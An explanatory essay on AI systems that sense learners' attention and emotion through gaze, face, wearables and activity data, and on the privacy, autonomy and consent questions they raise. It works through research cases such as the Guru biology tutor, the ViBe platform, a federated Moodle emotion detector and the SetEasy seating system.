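# AI that senses learners: privacy, autonomy and what students say they will accept

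## What sensing systems collect from learners, and what privacy and autonomy mean here

In education, sensing means recording a learner's gaze, face, voice, posture or body signals to infer attention or emotion. It is a recent branch of learning analytics, the practice of collecting and analysing data about learners to understand and improve their learning. Most learning analytics uses activity data, meaning the clicks, answers, typed text and times that a learning platform stores without any sensor. The branch that adds cameras, microphones and wearable devices is called multimodal learning analytics. *Lessons Learnt from a Multimodal Learning Analytics Deployment In-the-wild* (Martinez-Maldonado, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) dates the branch's formal beginning to a 2012 conference.

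Early projects put pressure-sensitive chairs in classrooms or gave students biometric wristbands, which was expensive and awkward to run. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* that interest has since moved to cameras, partly because students' laptops already have them. Much of the field still consists of prototypes and laboratory studies.

### Record, infer, respond

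These systems repeatedly record a signal, infer a state from it, such as confusion or distraction, and respond.

A sensing system could infer in several ways that a student working alone on a laptop in class is stuck on one step of a mathematics problem. It could time her and find that she has spent six minutes on a step that most of the class finished in two. It could track her gaze and find that her eyes keep returning to the same line or drift off the screen. Or it could film her face with a webcam and use a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to label her expression "frustrated". The system could then give her a system hint, which appears on her own screen where nobody else need see it, or send a teacher alert, which tells the teacher that she seems to need help so that the teacher can walk over. Han and colleagues made video scenarios for 132 Australian university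 students in which the signal was gaze or face and the response was a hint or a teacher's visit.

What a system senses and how it responds are separate design choices. A university could trigger hints using only the time a student spends on a step, or it could track gaze and share the results only with the student. Students can therefore object to the camera or to a visit from the teacher without objecting to both.

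People can also take over parts of the loop. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023), a review of 108 papers, divides automation into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. With a teacher alert, the software does the first two and a person decides what to do. With an automatic hint, the software does all four. It could instead stop after the analysis and offer the student a tip, which leaves the decision to her. Alfredo and colleagues treat automation and human control as two scales, so a system can be high on both.

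Inference is the least reliable stage. A student who spends six minutes on one step may be stuck, checking her work or away filling a water bottle. Sensors reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, report that there is no objective marker, in behaviour or in the brain, of mind wandering, the often unnoticed drift of attention from a task to unrelated thoughts. Researchers still train and check their detectors against learners' own reports, given either when a prompt interrupts them or when they notice a lapse. A very good detector would therefore be one that accurately predicts what learners would say if asked.

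### The signals

Two reviews cover most of the range. Becerra, Cobos and Lang (2025), in *Enhancing Online Learning by Integrating Biosensors and Multimodal Learning Analytics*, drew on 54 studies of computer-based learning that used body signals, and Bodonhelyi and colleagues on about fifty studies of mind wandering. Their accounts, together with work in physical classrooms and on school monitoring software, give this picture:

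| Signal | Where it comes from | What researchers or vendors take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Activity data | Clicks, answers, time on a step | Progress, effort, being stuck |
| Gaze | Eye tracker, eye-tracking glasses, webcam | Where attention rests; mind wandering |
| Face | Webcam | Confusion, frustration, excitement |
| Voice | Microphone | Turn-taking and coordination in a group |
| Posture and position | Camera, pressure-sensitive chair, position tag | Distraction, such as phone use; how a team divides its work |
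| Wearables | Headband, wristband | Mind wandering, stress, engagement |
| Typed text (also activity data) | Chats, emails, searches, documents | Gaps in understanding; signs of bullying or self-harm |

Gaze detectors use how long the eyes rest on a point, how often they jump and how wide the pupils open. According to Bodonhelyi and colleagues, dedicated eye trackers are costly and suited to laboratories, while webcams reach far more learners but are typically less accurate. Face video is hard to interpret because individuals and cultures differ in how much they show on their faces.

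Wearables collect signals from the learner's body. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, and electrodermal sensors measure changes in the skin's conductance that accompany arousal. In *E3Sense* (Anupkrishnan, 2026), participants wore an EEG headband, forehead skin sensors and eye-tracking glasses together. They watched educational videos in a laboratory and gave 450 ratings of their engagement on a five-level scale. The long-term aim is software that offers hints or changes pace when a learner struggles. So far the work is a proof of concept for recording the signals and making inferences from them, and the system does not yet respond to learners.

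Becerra and colleagues justify this extensive sensing by arguing that click logs often miss the emotional, social and bodily side of learning. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper on the governance of student data, similarly argues that engagement is too complex to infer safely from log data alone, and adds that digital traces also reflect students' unequal circumstances. The weakness of activity data can be read as a reason to add sensors or to make fewer guesses about learners.

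Systems without sensors are often less intrusive, but not always, because typed text may reveal more about a student than a glance does. Creel and Dixit, in *Privacy and Paternalism*, describe software that American schools install to protect students, which scans messages, emails and documents for words such as "suicide". In September 2021 the software in one Minneapolis district sent administrators more than 1,300 alerts. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that students may share personal matters and tentative questions with AI tutors that they would keep out of graded work, and that teachers' access to these chats could discourage them from asking for help. It proposes giving teachers a short summary of each session instead of the transcript.

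### Privacy, autonomy and the terms around them

Privacy has no single agreed definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry explains. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, alarmed by newspapers and photography, wrote of a right to be let alone, and their essay helped establish the idea of privacy as control over information about oneself. That idea suits learners well, so privacy here means a learner's control over who obtains information about them and what those people do with it. The stuck student has privacy if she can decide whether the record of her six minutes, or of her frown, goes to the teacher, the university or the company that sells the software.

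Creel and Dixit use a rival account by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information for a given setting. On this account, it matters how the teacher learns that the student is stuck. The teacher can learn it from the student's raised hand or from a software alert, but the alert comes from a different sender and on terms that the student did not set.

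Social privacy is narrower, and means keeping struggles and feelings from people such as teachers and classmates. Raynes-Goldie (2010), in *Aliases, creeping, and wall cleaning*, contrasted it with institutional privacy after a year of fieldwork on Facebook use in Toronto. Younger users there cared about privacy but worried mainly about the social kind. A university can encrypt every file and still breach a student's social privacy by sending a teacher across the room to her desk. Activity data alone can also breach social privacy. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, examined a tool that drew a class's online discussion as a network, using posts and comments that classmates could already read. The layout put the least active students at the edge of the picture, where they were easier to spot and might feel embarrassed.

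Autonomy is a learner's say over whether a system is used on them, and over how and when they learn and get help. A student can lose either one separately. If the webcam starts without anyone asking her, she has lost her say over the system. Even if she agreed to the webcam, a hint that pops up just as she is about to work the step out takes away her say over her learning. Surveys tend to measure say over the system better than say over learning. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of autonomy covered only the ability to accept or decline a system, though students' written comments ranged more widely.

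Transparency means telling learners what a system collects, how it judges them, who sees the result and what can go wrong. Learners who are told only once may forget. Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues used sensors in nursing classes at Monash University in Australia, where students cared for patient manikins in teams of four, and afterwards interviewed 20 of the students. They remembered the wristband, the microphone and the position tag, but only two mentioned that cameras had filmed them too. Video was already routine in those classes, which may be why the others forgot it.

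Consent is a learner's agreement to all this, and it is meaningful only if the learner understood what would happen and could have refused. Legal rules differ on who must agree and how. The usual method is a single form at the start of term. Han and colleagues propose dynamic consent, in which the software asks again at relevant moments and the learner can change the answer. It might ask the stuck student privately whether she would like a tip, and only then whether she would like her teacher to come.

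### Where privacy and autonomy coincide, and where they part

If a university turns on gaze tracking for everyone and allows no opt-out, a student loses privacy because she cannot control who learns about her attention, and autonomy because she had no say in whether the software would watch her. *Learning analytics and higher education* (Jones, 2019) argues more generally that control over personal information promotes autonomy. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in a 1983 ruling on a national census that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to make their own plans and decisions. Because losses of privacy and autonomy so often occur together, a student who dislikes the camera may complain of either one and mean much the same thing.

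There are four situations, though, in which protecting a learner's information and respecting a learner's choice pull in different directions.

A learner may want to share more, as when the stuck student turns on her webcam to get hints sooner. She has exercised her autonomy and, if privacy is control, kept her privacy too, but others now hold more information about her. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2013) argues that consent to the use of personal data is often not meaningful, and that privacy's costs and benefits should be assessed cumulatively, not only for each individual. The student's choice may also affect classmates who shared nothing, because software can use what it learns from her face to make guesses about those who resemble her.

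Students who refuse sensing may get less help. If a hint depends on the webcam, a student who covers the lens keeps her information private but has less control over when she gets help, because she waits longer for the hint. Han and colleagues point out that students who opt out may forgo learning benefits. Chen and Zhu encountered a milder conflict, in which letting students hide their names from classmates in the discussion network would protect them but make the tool less useful. How much students lose by refusing depends on the software. If time on a step can trigger an equally good hint, they lose nothing by refusing the camera. Otherwise, the gain from the camera should be commensurate with students' privacy and autonomy, the standard proposed in *Student Privacy in Learning Analytics*.

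A ban protects students who would have clicked "yes" without reading, but it also takes the choice away from those who had thought it over and wanted the hints. Solove sees a dilemma here, because paternalistic rules are the obvious remedy for hollow consent but deny people the freedom to choose even more directly. Age complicates this further. Creel and Dixit describe two views of children, one in which responsible adults protect them and decide for them, and another in which they need room to explore in order to develop autonomy. The first view does not reliably favour privacy, because it allows parents and schools to keep outsiders away from a child's records while reading her messages themselves.

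Finally, a camera that films the whole room cannot easily leave out one person who refuses. Han and colleagues prefer sensing on personal devices partly for this reason. Individually worn sensors make it easier to leave someone out, but a refusal then affects other people. In the Monash nursing classes, 261 of 461 enrolled students consented in 2021, and 138 of 358 in 2022. These figures show what students did when asked, but not whether those who didn't consent disliked the sensors or were reluctant to join a study. Where a teammate had not consented, the team's feedback had gaps. One student wrote that she could not judge her own communication because most of it had been with a colleague whose data was missing. The senior teachers later suggested building the system into every simulation and asking consent only for keeping the data for research. That would fill the gaps, but students could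 no longer choose to go without sensors in class.

Writers on the subject take three main views. Some favour sensing attention and emotion so that help reaches learners who need it but do not ask. Others would allow sensing only under the learner's control. For example, it could run on the learner's own device and stay off until the learner turns it on, and the learner would decide whether a teacher is told. A third group would keep sensing out of education and rely on activity data, teachers' observation and students' requests for help to identify who is stuck.

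## The case for sensing attention and emotion

Most people who argue for sensing also build it. Their argument starts with tutors, who routinely ask a question when they notice a student drifting off. Teaching software mostly cannot do this, because it receives only what the student types and clicks. In *Automated Gaze-Based Mind Wandering Detection during Computerized Learning in Classrooms*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues see this as a deficiency that researchers should fix. In *Zone out no more*, D'Mello, Mills and colleagues propose that learning software should detect mind wandering and respond to it as it happens. Sidney D'Mello, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, worked on both papers.

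### Why builders do not wait for a raised hand

Learners' minds wander for roughly 30% of study time, whatever the learning situation, according to Bodonhelyi and colleagues. Hutt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies of digital learning that found a correlation of −0.24 between mind wandering and learning. That corresponds to about 6% of the variation in learning outcomes, close to the 7% that Bodonhelyi and colleagues report. The people building these systems argue that a student who drifts misses a concept and then cannot follow whatever builds on it. That is plausible, but a student who finds biology baffling may drift and score badly for the same reason, so the correlation does not show how much she would gain if something brought her attention back.

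The evidence on emotion is thinner than the evidence on attention. Feng, Fleig and colleagues argue in *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) that good tutoring depends partly on recognising confusion, frustration and engagement, especially in students who say little. Han and colleagues describe attention as a well-established indicator of learning, but they consider the link between learning and AI-detected emotions more ambiguous and more dependent on context. For example, a confused student may be about to understand something or about to give up.

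Teachers cannot easily track attention and emotion themselves, because a class may have 30 students and the signs are faint even at close range. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, D'Mello found that mind wandering is hard to spot because a student who has zoned out may be looking straight at the screen. The student may not know either. Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Gaze to Guidance* that people do not reliably notice when their understanding is breaking down, and cannot always say why they are stuck or what help they need, so they may not ask for it.

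Activity data could fill the gap, but people who build sensing systems object that it comes too late. A wrong quiz answer may show that a student missed an explanation ten minutes earlier, when repeating it would have been easy. Activity data is also sparse while students listen. Guru, the biology tutoring software that Hutt and colleagues used, opens with a lecture phase in which an animated tutor takes about three turns for each one the student takes. Students reported that their minds wandered most in the phases where the tutor talked a lot. Students click little while they listen, but their eyes keep moving. However, researchers have also tried to detect mind wandering without sensors, using reading times and the difficulty of the text.

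### How builders make a detector

The work on Guru followed the usual steps, starting with collecting labels, or examples of the state the builders wanted to detect. While 135 high-school students learned biology, the software paused every 90 to 120 seconds, beeped and asked whether they were zoning out. Students pressed one key for no, another if they had zoned out on purpose and a third if they had done so unintentionally. Before starting, they had to answer questions to show they understood what counted as zoning out.

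These labels are imperfect, because some students do not answer truthfully and others do not realise that their attention has drifted. D'Mello's group therefore also checked the detector against how much biology the students learned. Students whose eye movements more often matched the zoning-out pattern learned less, as the researchers expected if the detector worked.

To label emotions, researchers often have trained observers watch learners live or on video and note what each one seems to feel. A detector trained on these labels predicts an observer's judgement, so a student who hides her frustration well may fool both the observer and the detector.

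The next step is to choose the features, which are the measurements the detector uses. Guru's builders used a $99 eye tracker that sat below the laptop screen. From the last 30 seconds of gaze, their software identified fixations, when the eye rests on one point, and saccades, the jumps in between. When people's minds wander, they tend to make fewer and longer fixations and to blink more. The software summarised each half-minute in 57 numbers, such as the number and length of fixations. None of the 57 depended on what the screen was showing, so the detector could tolerate gaze locations that were slightly inaccurate. For faces, the features are often action units, standard codes for facial muscle movements such as knitting the eyebrows, which software can estimate from a webcam picture.

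The builders then paired the features from each stretch of gaze with the student's answer and trained a classifier on the pairs. Guru's classifier is a Bayesian network, which combines many uncertain clues into one probability, here the probability that the student's mind is wandering. The builders tested the finished detector on 39 students who had not supplied any of the training data. Bodonhelyi and colleagues found that several other studies tested detectors on the same people who had trained them, which makes a detector look more accurate than it would be with a new class.

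Finally, the builders had to decide what probability should set off a response. *Breaking out of the Lab*, by Hutt, Krasich and colleagues, describes the rule they gave Guru. The detector produced a new probability every second. Guru did nothing below 0.05 and responded above 0.7. In between, the probability set the chance of a response, so 0.45 gave a 45% chance. Whatever the probability, Guru held back if it had responded in the last 90 seconds or if the student was typing. After a pilot with honours students produced few responses, the builders lowered the upper limit to 0.6.

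Some newer systems use large language models instead of training on labelled examples. In Danry and colleagues' system, the learner wears glasses that film what is in front of her and mark the point she is looking at with a red dot. Every half second, a language model records the word or object under the dot. When she finishes the passage, the model checks these records for signs of difficulty, such as lingering or rereading. Feng and colleagues use fixed cut-offs to turn facial movements into words, so that a measured intensity between 1.0 and 1.6 for the eyebrow muscle becomes "slightly knits eyebrows". The AI tutor receives that phrase along with the conversation and infers what it might mean. The team chose the cut-offs by discussing them internally and trying the system on its own members. Doing without labels saves a great deal of work, but builders lose the learners' reports they could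 have checked the detector against. Danry and colleagues partly made up for this by showing participants the analysis of their own reading and asking how accurate it was.

### Help for the learner, information for the teacher

A system hint is meant to bring the learner's attention back and teach her what she missed. To decide what such a hint should contain, Guru's builders interviewed 25 students and held a half-day session with three biology teachers. About a third of the students said that hearing a teacher say their name helped them pay attention. The teachers suggested calling on students by name and asking a question about the immediate topic. The finished version of Guru either repeated the last point, with a reminder that it would be on the quiz, or asked a question about it. Half the time, it used the student's first name.

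The hints were hard to time. Some early testers called them abrupt, while others did not notice them at all. In pilots by Danry and colleagues, interruptions frustrated readers even when the system was right about what had confused them, so the team moved the help to the end of the passage. In *AttentiveLearn* (Liu, Feick and colleagues, 2026), students watched lectures in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and afterwards a phone app quizzed them on the sections they had paid least attention to. Later help interrupts less, but it loses some of its advantage over activity data, because an ordinary quiz after the lecture could also show what a student missed.

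Displays and alerts are meant to help teachers divide limited time among many students. An alert concerns one student, while a dashboard can show that half the class has stopped paying attention, so the teacher can explain the point again. Han and colleagues quote a description of teachers in this role as "orchestrators" who decide when and how to use the software's information. *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025) applies this idea to English lessons with a gaze dashboard that includes a conversational AI assistant. Teachers may also know things that sensors can't detect, such as that a student was up all night with a sick brother.

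Teachers and designers can use the same data after class to find where students stop paying attention in a lesson. Hutt and colleagues suggest reports that flag the sections with the most mind wandering, so that someone can rewrite them. These reports need not name any student, and they place the fault in the lesson rather than in the student, as a hint or an alert does. The Hechinger Report's writer, uneasy about software that nudges teenagers out of every daydream, thought this might be the best use of the research. The researchers replied that they wanted to limit only persistent inattention that was harming students' work, not all mind wandering.

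### Withheld help as a harm

The ethical argument for sensing rests on beneficence, the duty to do people good, which writers on AI ethics adopted from medical ethics. Han and colleagues explain that in education, this duty requires technology to meaningfully support students' learning, engagement and development. A defender of sensing can argue that keeping cameras out of classrooms also does harm, although debates tend to focus on the harms of using them. If a school could easily find out that a student is lost and then help her, choosing not to look would leave her without that help. Such harm, like a student quietly giving up on chemistry, also gets less public attention than a leaked video.

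The argument for sensing is strongest for students who are badly served now. Confident students ask for help and get it, and families who hire a private tutor are paying partly for someone to notice when their child stops following. Quiet students, and students who do not know they are lost, have neither advantage. Reaching them depends partly on cost. Hutt and colleagues chose a cheap tracker over laboratory models costing thousands partly so that whole classes could use it, though they concede that some underfunded schools might still be unable to afford it.

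Some evidence supports the idea that weaker students gain most. In the classroom trial of Guru, hints improved memory three weeks later only for students who had started with little knowledge and received exactly one hint. Students who drifted repeatedly, and so received several hints, did not benefit in the same way. Hutt and colleagues suspect that these students had a different problem, such as a lack of interest, that a hint could not fix. This kind of help may therefore not work for some of the students who matter most to the beneficence argument.

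Beneficence creates a duty to use only what has been shown to work. Doctors do harm by withholding a treatment that works, but they have no duty to offer an unproven one. Han and colleagues insist on evidence of educational value, and judge that sensing systems still lack strong evidence.

### What builders say about privacy

The builders' main reply on privacy is that a system need not keep what it captures. Guru's builders could not record video of students because of privacy concerns, so their software extracted facial features live and discarded the images. Some details, such as skin texture, could not be recovered later, and the builders think that richer features might have made the face data more useful. *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025), which concerns software that rates teaching, likewise recommends deleting classroom recordings once the features have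 been extracted.

Deleting the video protects students against leaks and against someone reusing the footage for another purpose. It does less for their social privacy, because a label that remains, such as "distracted for 40% of the lesson", is embarrassing and easy to pass on. Without the video, a student also has no evidence to show that the label was wrong.

In a second reply, *Artificial Intelligence in Elementary STEM Education* (2025) proposes that schools use the least identifying sensor that does the job. For instance, a heat sensor with a grid of 8 by 8 pixels can detect that someone is in a seat and roughly how they are sitting without showing their face, but it cannot show whether they are confused. Under the same principle, schools would measure participation with anonymised activity logs and use cameras only where the logs had failed.

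A laptop can also process video from its own camera, so that no video has to leave the machine. Training a detector normally means collecting many people's recordings in one place, but Bodonhelyi and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting adjustments. These measures control where the data goes, but they do not give the learner a say over whether the camera is on. Hutt and colleagues wanted students not to feel watched, but in the pilot rounds they waited until afterwards to tell students that Guru had been responding to their wandering attention, to see whether anyone would notice.

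### What the case needs to be true

Detection has to be accurate enough for the response it triggers. Guru's builders call their detector's accuracy moderate and designed its hints to "fail soft", so that a mistaken hint does little harm. For example, a student who was listening all along hears a sentence about diffusion twice. A mistaken teacher alert does more harm, because the teacher comes to the desk of a student who was fine and may think differently of her afterward. Better sensors will not remove every mistake. Some of Danry and colleagues' participants said that the system mistook rereading for struggle, and one had reread the parts they understood best.

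Sensing must also add something that activity data cannot provide. The Guru trial compared gaze-triggered hints with no hints, and with hints timed according to earlier students' patterns of mind wandering. This comparison tests whether responding to a particular student's gaze helps, but not whether hints triggered by her answers or response times would have worked as well.

Learners also need to find sensing tolerable, for practical as well as ethical reasons. Han and colleagues warn that students who feel uncomfortable being monitored may change their behaviour, and even play up to the system or deceive it. For example, a student who realises that a fixed stare triggers a prompt can keep moving her eyes while thinking about something else.

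## The case for sensing only under the learner's control

Human-centred designers plan systems around the people who will use them. They and some researchers on the ethics of learning analytics think students object mainly to sensing that someone else has switched on, with consequences that someone else has chosen. If so, a university can address students' discomfort by letting them switch the sensing on and off, without giving up the technology.

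On this view, obeying the law is not enough. *Beyond Compliance* asks universities to tell students in plain language what the software monitors, show them their own records and give them a way to contest a mistaken inference. Its example is an early-alert score from 0 to 100, based on missed logins, missing assignments, attendance and grades. Any student who reaches 60 goes on an adviser's list. A university may legally calculate that score without its students knowing it exists.

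### Do students object to sensing, or to having it imposed?

Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning*, studied ViBe, a platform used in an internship programme for Indian undergraduates. ViBe's webcam software checks throughout each video that the enrolled student is present and alone. If something seems wrong for about two seconds, the video stops and goes back to the start of the segment. Without mentioning monitoring, the researchers asked 15 people who had dropped out and 36 who had carried on to describe studying on the platform. Eighteen brought up monitoring, and none objected to being observed as such. They complained that the software mistook a sip of water or a turn of the head for distraction, and that they then had to watch the segment again.

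This only partly supports the designers. ViBe's sensing was compulsory, and these students did not complain about that. They objected to losing their progress, which is a loss of control over their learning more than over the system. Their silence is weak evidence that students accept compulsory sensing, as Meenakshi V and colleagues acknowledge, because students who reject monitoring outright may never have enrolled. Of the seven dropouts who mentioned monitoring, four gave it as their main reason for leaving, but two of those four were referring to the platform's rules on scores and playback, not its camera.

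*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) fits the designers' view better. Disabled students told interviewers that they wanted to choose among the features of exam-monitoring software. One wanted a say over the camera, and others wanted a say over control of their mouse or the use of their data to train later versions. Exam software looks for cheating, though, so students may judge it more harshly than software that offers them help. However, students in Han and colleagues' experiment disliked sensing even when it led only to a hint on their own screen. If they were given a switch, many of them might use it mainly to keep the camera off.

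### Five design directions

Han and colleagues recommend that designers use less intrusive signals where possible, such as the time a student takes or her answers to questions on the platform. One participant had made a similar suggestion, for software that works out how long the class usually needs and offers a hint without anyone else knowing. If a university does use sensing, Han and colleagues would put it on the student's own laptop, so that she can decide whether to install it and when it runs.

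Students should trigger hints themselves, or at least be able to dismiss an offer. They should also be able to set how often offers appear and see why one has appeared. A hint button requires the student to notice that she is stuck, which people who build sensing systems say students often fail to do. If the software offers hints instead, it can detect that she is stuck and let her decide how to respond.

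Teachers would step in only when a student asks or has agreed beforehand, and would otherwise see only trends across the class. "Calling the teacher without asking me is distracting and feels forced," one student wrote. The teacher could reply in a private chat instead of walking over, and would learn to present help as collaboration rather than correction.

The last two directions concern timing. Under dynamic consent, the software would ask again for permission to sense at moments such as the start of a difficult task. It would also message the student privately before any alert to a teacher.

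Under these rules, the lesson would go differently for the student stuck on her mathematics problem. Before she starts, her laptop displays the question "Do you want sensing enabled during this task?" She declines, so the software has only her clicks and timings. Six minutes into the step, a small message appears: "You've been on this step for a while, would you like a tip?" She dismisses it because she is still checking her algebra. Later she asks for the tip, reads it and is still stuck, so the software displays "Would you like your teacher to help?" She accepts, and the teacher, who until now has seen only that a third of the class is slow on this step, writes to her in a chat window.

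If she had accepted sensing, the laptop could also have used her gaze. The only benefit in this invented case would have been that the tip might have appeared after three minutes instead of six. The laptop would then have shown her another question, "Would you like your observed attentional status to be shared with your teacher?" She could have refused that and still taken the tip, provided she understood what "attentional status" meant.

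Han and colleagues did not build such a system. They based the directions on students' reactions to videos, and they point out that watching a scenario differs from struggling with a learning task.

### Keeping recordings close to the student

The switch determines whether the camera runs, and engineers can also limit what happens to a recording once it exists. Builders of sensing systems point out that the student's own laptop can analyse the video and then delete it. A computer in the school can do the same for a whole class, in which case the recordings leave the students' laptops but stay in the building.

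Designers can train the system with federated learning, in which devices share only their adjustments to a common model. Each adjustment is a list of changes to the numbers inside the model. In the simplest version, a server averages the lists from N devices to get the new adjustment, Δw = (1/N) × (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N), where Δw₁ comes from device 1 and so on. The server updates the model, sends it out again and repeats the process.

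Predicting how students will perform does not require a camera. *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (2025) made such predictions by applying federated learning to records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. It compared plain averaging with FedProx, a method for cases where the data differ greatly from one device to another. Such differences are normal in education because each laptop mostly holds one student's work.

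Federated learning leaves some trace of the student, because her device uses her data to calculate the model adjustment it sends to the server. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the adjustment in transit, but the server still has to use it.

Class-level totals, like those on the dashboards developers propose, hide students' names from the teacher. They protect students much better in a large lecture than in a seminar of six, where the teacher can probably guess which students were counted.

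### An emotion detector in Moodle

In *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025) describe an emotion detector that combines most of these protections. They added it to Moodle, a widely used learning platform, and tried it with 150 students in the technology faculty of a university in Ecuador. The students' own phones, tablets and laptops analysed their faces, their voices and what they wrote in forums and assignments. A separate model for each source gave every emotion a probability, and the system chose the emotion with the highest weighted average. Students received encouraging messages or advice, and teachers saw class-level reports.

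Students gave explicit consent and could withdraw it later, and the system then deleted their data. Deletion alone would not undo what the shared model had already learned from a student's adjustments.

The researchers report that 87% of the labels the system gave were correct (its precision) and that it found 85% of the cases it should have found (its recall). They list DeepFace, which collects everyone's data on a central server, at 90% precision, so keeping the data local seems to have lowered precision only slightly. The detector was weaker on the emotions most likely to mean that a learner needs help. Two educational psychologists reviewed 120 labelled cases and agreed with about 85% of the labels for happiness, but only 73% for frustration and 70% for anxiety.

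The claimed benefits are larger than the evidence supports. Participation, which covered forum activity, submitted assignments and requests for feedback, rose from 67.5% to 77.6%, and the average grade rose from 71.2% to 79.7%. The researchers present these as gains of 15% and 12%, but those are relative figures; the gains are about 10 and 8.5 percentage points. They compared one semester before the system was introduced with one semester after, without a comparison group, so easier courses, more lenient marking or more experienced students could explain the rise. They also ran no tests of statistical significance. They admit in their discussion that the figures do not establish cause, but their conclusion treats them as support for the system's effectiveness.

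Even a real gain would be hard to attribute to the sensing. Teachers used the reports to adjust workloads around midterm exams, which might have raised grades wherever the information came from. The system also read forum posts as well as faces, so the results don't show that it needed the camera. Students whom the system labelled motivated had average grades of 85%, against 65% for those it labelled frustrated, but bad grades also make people frustrated.

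The teacher's view is less anonymous than the class-level reports suggest. A sample screen shows the instructor a single forum post labeled "anxiety", with a confidence score. The student's name does not appear, but a teacher who has read the forum may well know who wrote the post. The 42 students who answered a trust questionnaire rated their confidence in the system's privacy at 4.4 out of 5, yet the paper also lists students' views of the system's privacy protection among the things it did not evaluate.

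### A classroom computer that assigns seats

Xie, Yang and Liu (2026), in *A Multi-Modal Classroom Engagement Assessment and Seating Optimization Framework*, describe SetEasy, which they tried for four weeks with 23 high-school students in southern China. The students wore wristbands that measured their pulse, skin and movement. A 4K camera at the front of the room checked once a second for behaviours such as raising a hand, dozing and using a phone. A model learned to predict engagement from these data and a short questionnaire after each class. Every week the software proposed a seating plan, which the teacher could change.

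All the processing took place on the teacher's classroom computer. Students and their guardians gave written consent, and each student had a random ten-digit code. Xie and colleagues state that the system never writes raw wristband or video data to disk and deletes them immediately. Later they write that the wristbands and cameras upload their data after every class to a folder on that same computer, and that a weekly process gathers the wristband logs into a database. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and a student who consented because of the first would have no practical way to find out about the uploads.

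The codes also hide little from the teacher, because SetEasy displays its results as a seat-by-seat heatmap of the classroom and the teacher knows who sits where. Students have little say once they have signed, since the software and the teacher decide the seating. Xie and colleagues report that average engagement rose from 0.30 to 0.70 after the software rearranged the class. They had no comparison class, and their introduction puts the rise at about 45%, although those two figures imply more than 130%.

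### Where control runs out

Moodle and SetEasy both protect students mainly from outsiders, because labels still reach the teacher. Local processing also doesn't stop a hint from interrupting a student who is thinking. Designers respond that they therefore want both kinds of protection, so that the recording stays on the machine and the student controls the hint and the alert. SetEasy shows that a school can adopt local processing without giving students that control.

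Asking at every step interrupts students often, however. If the software displays two consent questions and one offer of a tip for each task, a student who does six tasks in a lesson sees up to 18 messages. ViBe gives some idea of how interruptions accumulate. Its camera raised 14,529 flags for 448 students in about two and a half months, with a median of 20 per flagged student and a maximum of 253. Yet among the 103 students whose flags the researchers could match with survey answers, those with higher flag rates did not report feeling noticeably less at ease. One explanation is that the harm depends on how severe interruptions are, not how many there are, which would favour small messages that students can dismiss, but the sample is too small to settle this.

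In reply, the designers propose asking for consent only at important moments and letting students set the frequency. Software could also remember a student's answer, but that soon becomes much like the single form that dynamic consent was meant to replace. One compromise would be to keep the answer until the sensor or the recipient of the data changes, and then ask again.

Meenakshi V and colleagues suggest that ViBe pause the video and let the student dismiss the interruption, instead of sending her back to the start of the segment. They acknowledge that a pause anyone can dismiss enforces nothing, and that some students liked the enforcement. One said that having to keep the video open stopped them from multitasking. The researchers propose recording dismissals and showing them to the instructor. But then each dismissal in effect alerts the teacher, and a student who wants to look attentive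 has a reason to stop dismissing. Letting her choose the strict setting for herself would respect her autonomy more.

Room cameras remain a problem. If another student had joined the SetEasy class and refused, she could have left off the wristband, but the camera at the front would still have filmed her. Education researchers faced the same problem long before AI sensing. *Collecting classroom video on a budget* (2009) describes telling students that anyone who refused might still appear on tape, but that the researcher would blur them and dub over their words before using the recording. Students who refused could also sit at a table that was not being taped. Blurring protects a student from people who watch the recording later, but software that analyses the video live would have to identify her before it could ignore her, or ignore her seat, which would work only if nobody moved.

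The personal devices that Han and colleagues prefer solve most of the problem, but they don't show how a group works together. They can still pick up other people. One ViBe student reported that a video would not register as complete because of a neighbour's noise.

The hardest question for this view is what to do when a student refuses help she needs. Chen and Zhu cite the argument that educational institutions have an "obligation to act" to support learning, and a school with evidence that a student is lost may not feel free to ignore it just because she closed a message. Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, cite classroom studies in which teachers wanted alerts, and more say over who works with whom, because students do not always choose what helps them learn. For example, friends who pair up may spend the time chatting. In their own study, 16 school students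 and 15 teachers in Germany discussed storyboards of classroom AI. The two groups differed over how far to trust AI and over sharing data, and what they wanted depended heavily on how well teachers and students already got on.

One reply is to divide control decision by decision. Nagashima and colleagues separate control over content, help, data and collaboration, and a student need not have the same amount of each. For *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues worked with 15 American educators on AI support for career exploration. The educators wanted to decide when the software draws an inference about a student from her activity, whether it keeps that inference, who sees it and what happens next. Designers would give students much the same powers, so educators' and students' decisions could conflict. But Chen and colleagues also point to research in which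 teachers and students both have a high degree of control. For instance, a student could decide whether her camera runs, while her teacher decides when to check on someone who has made no progress for ten minutes.

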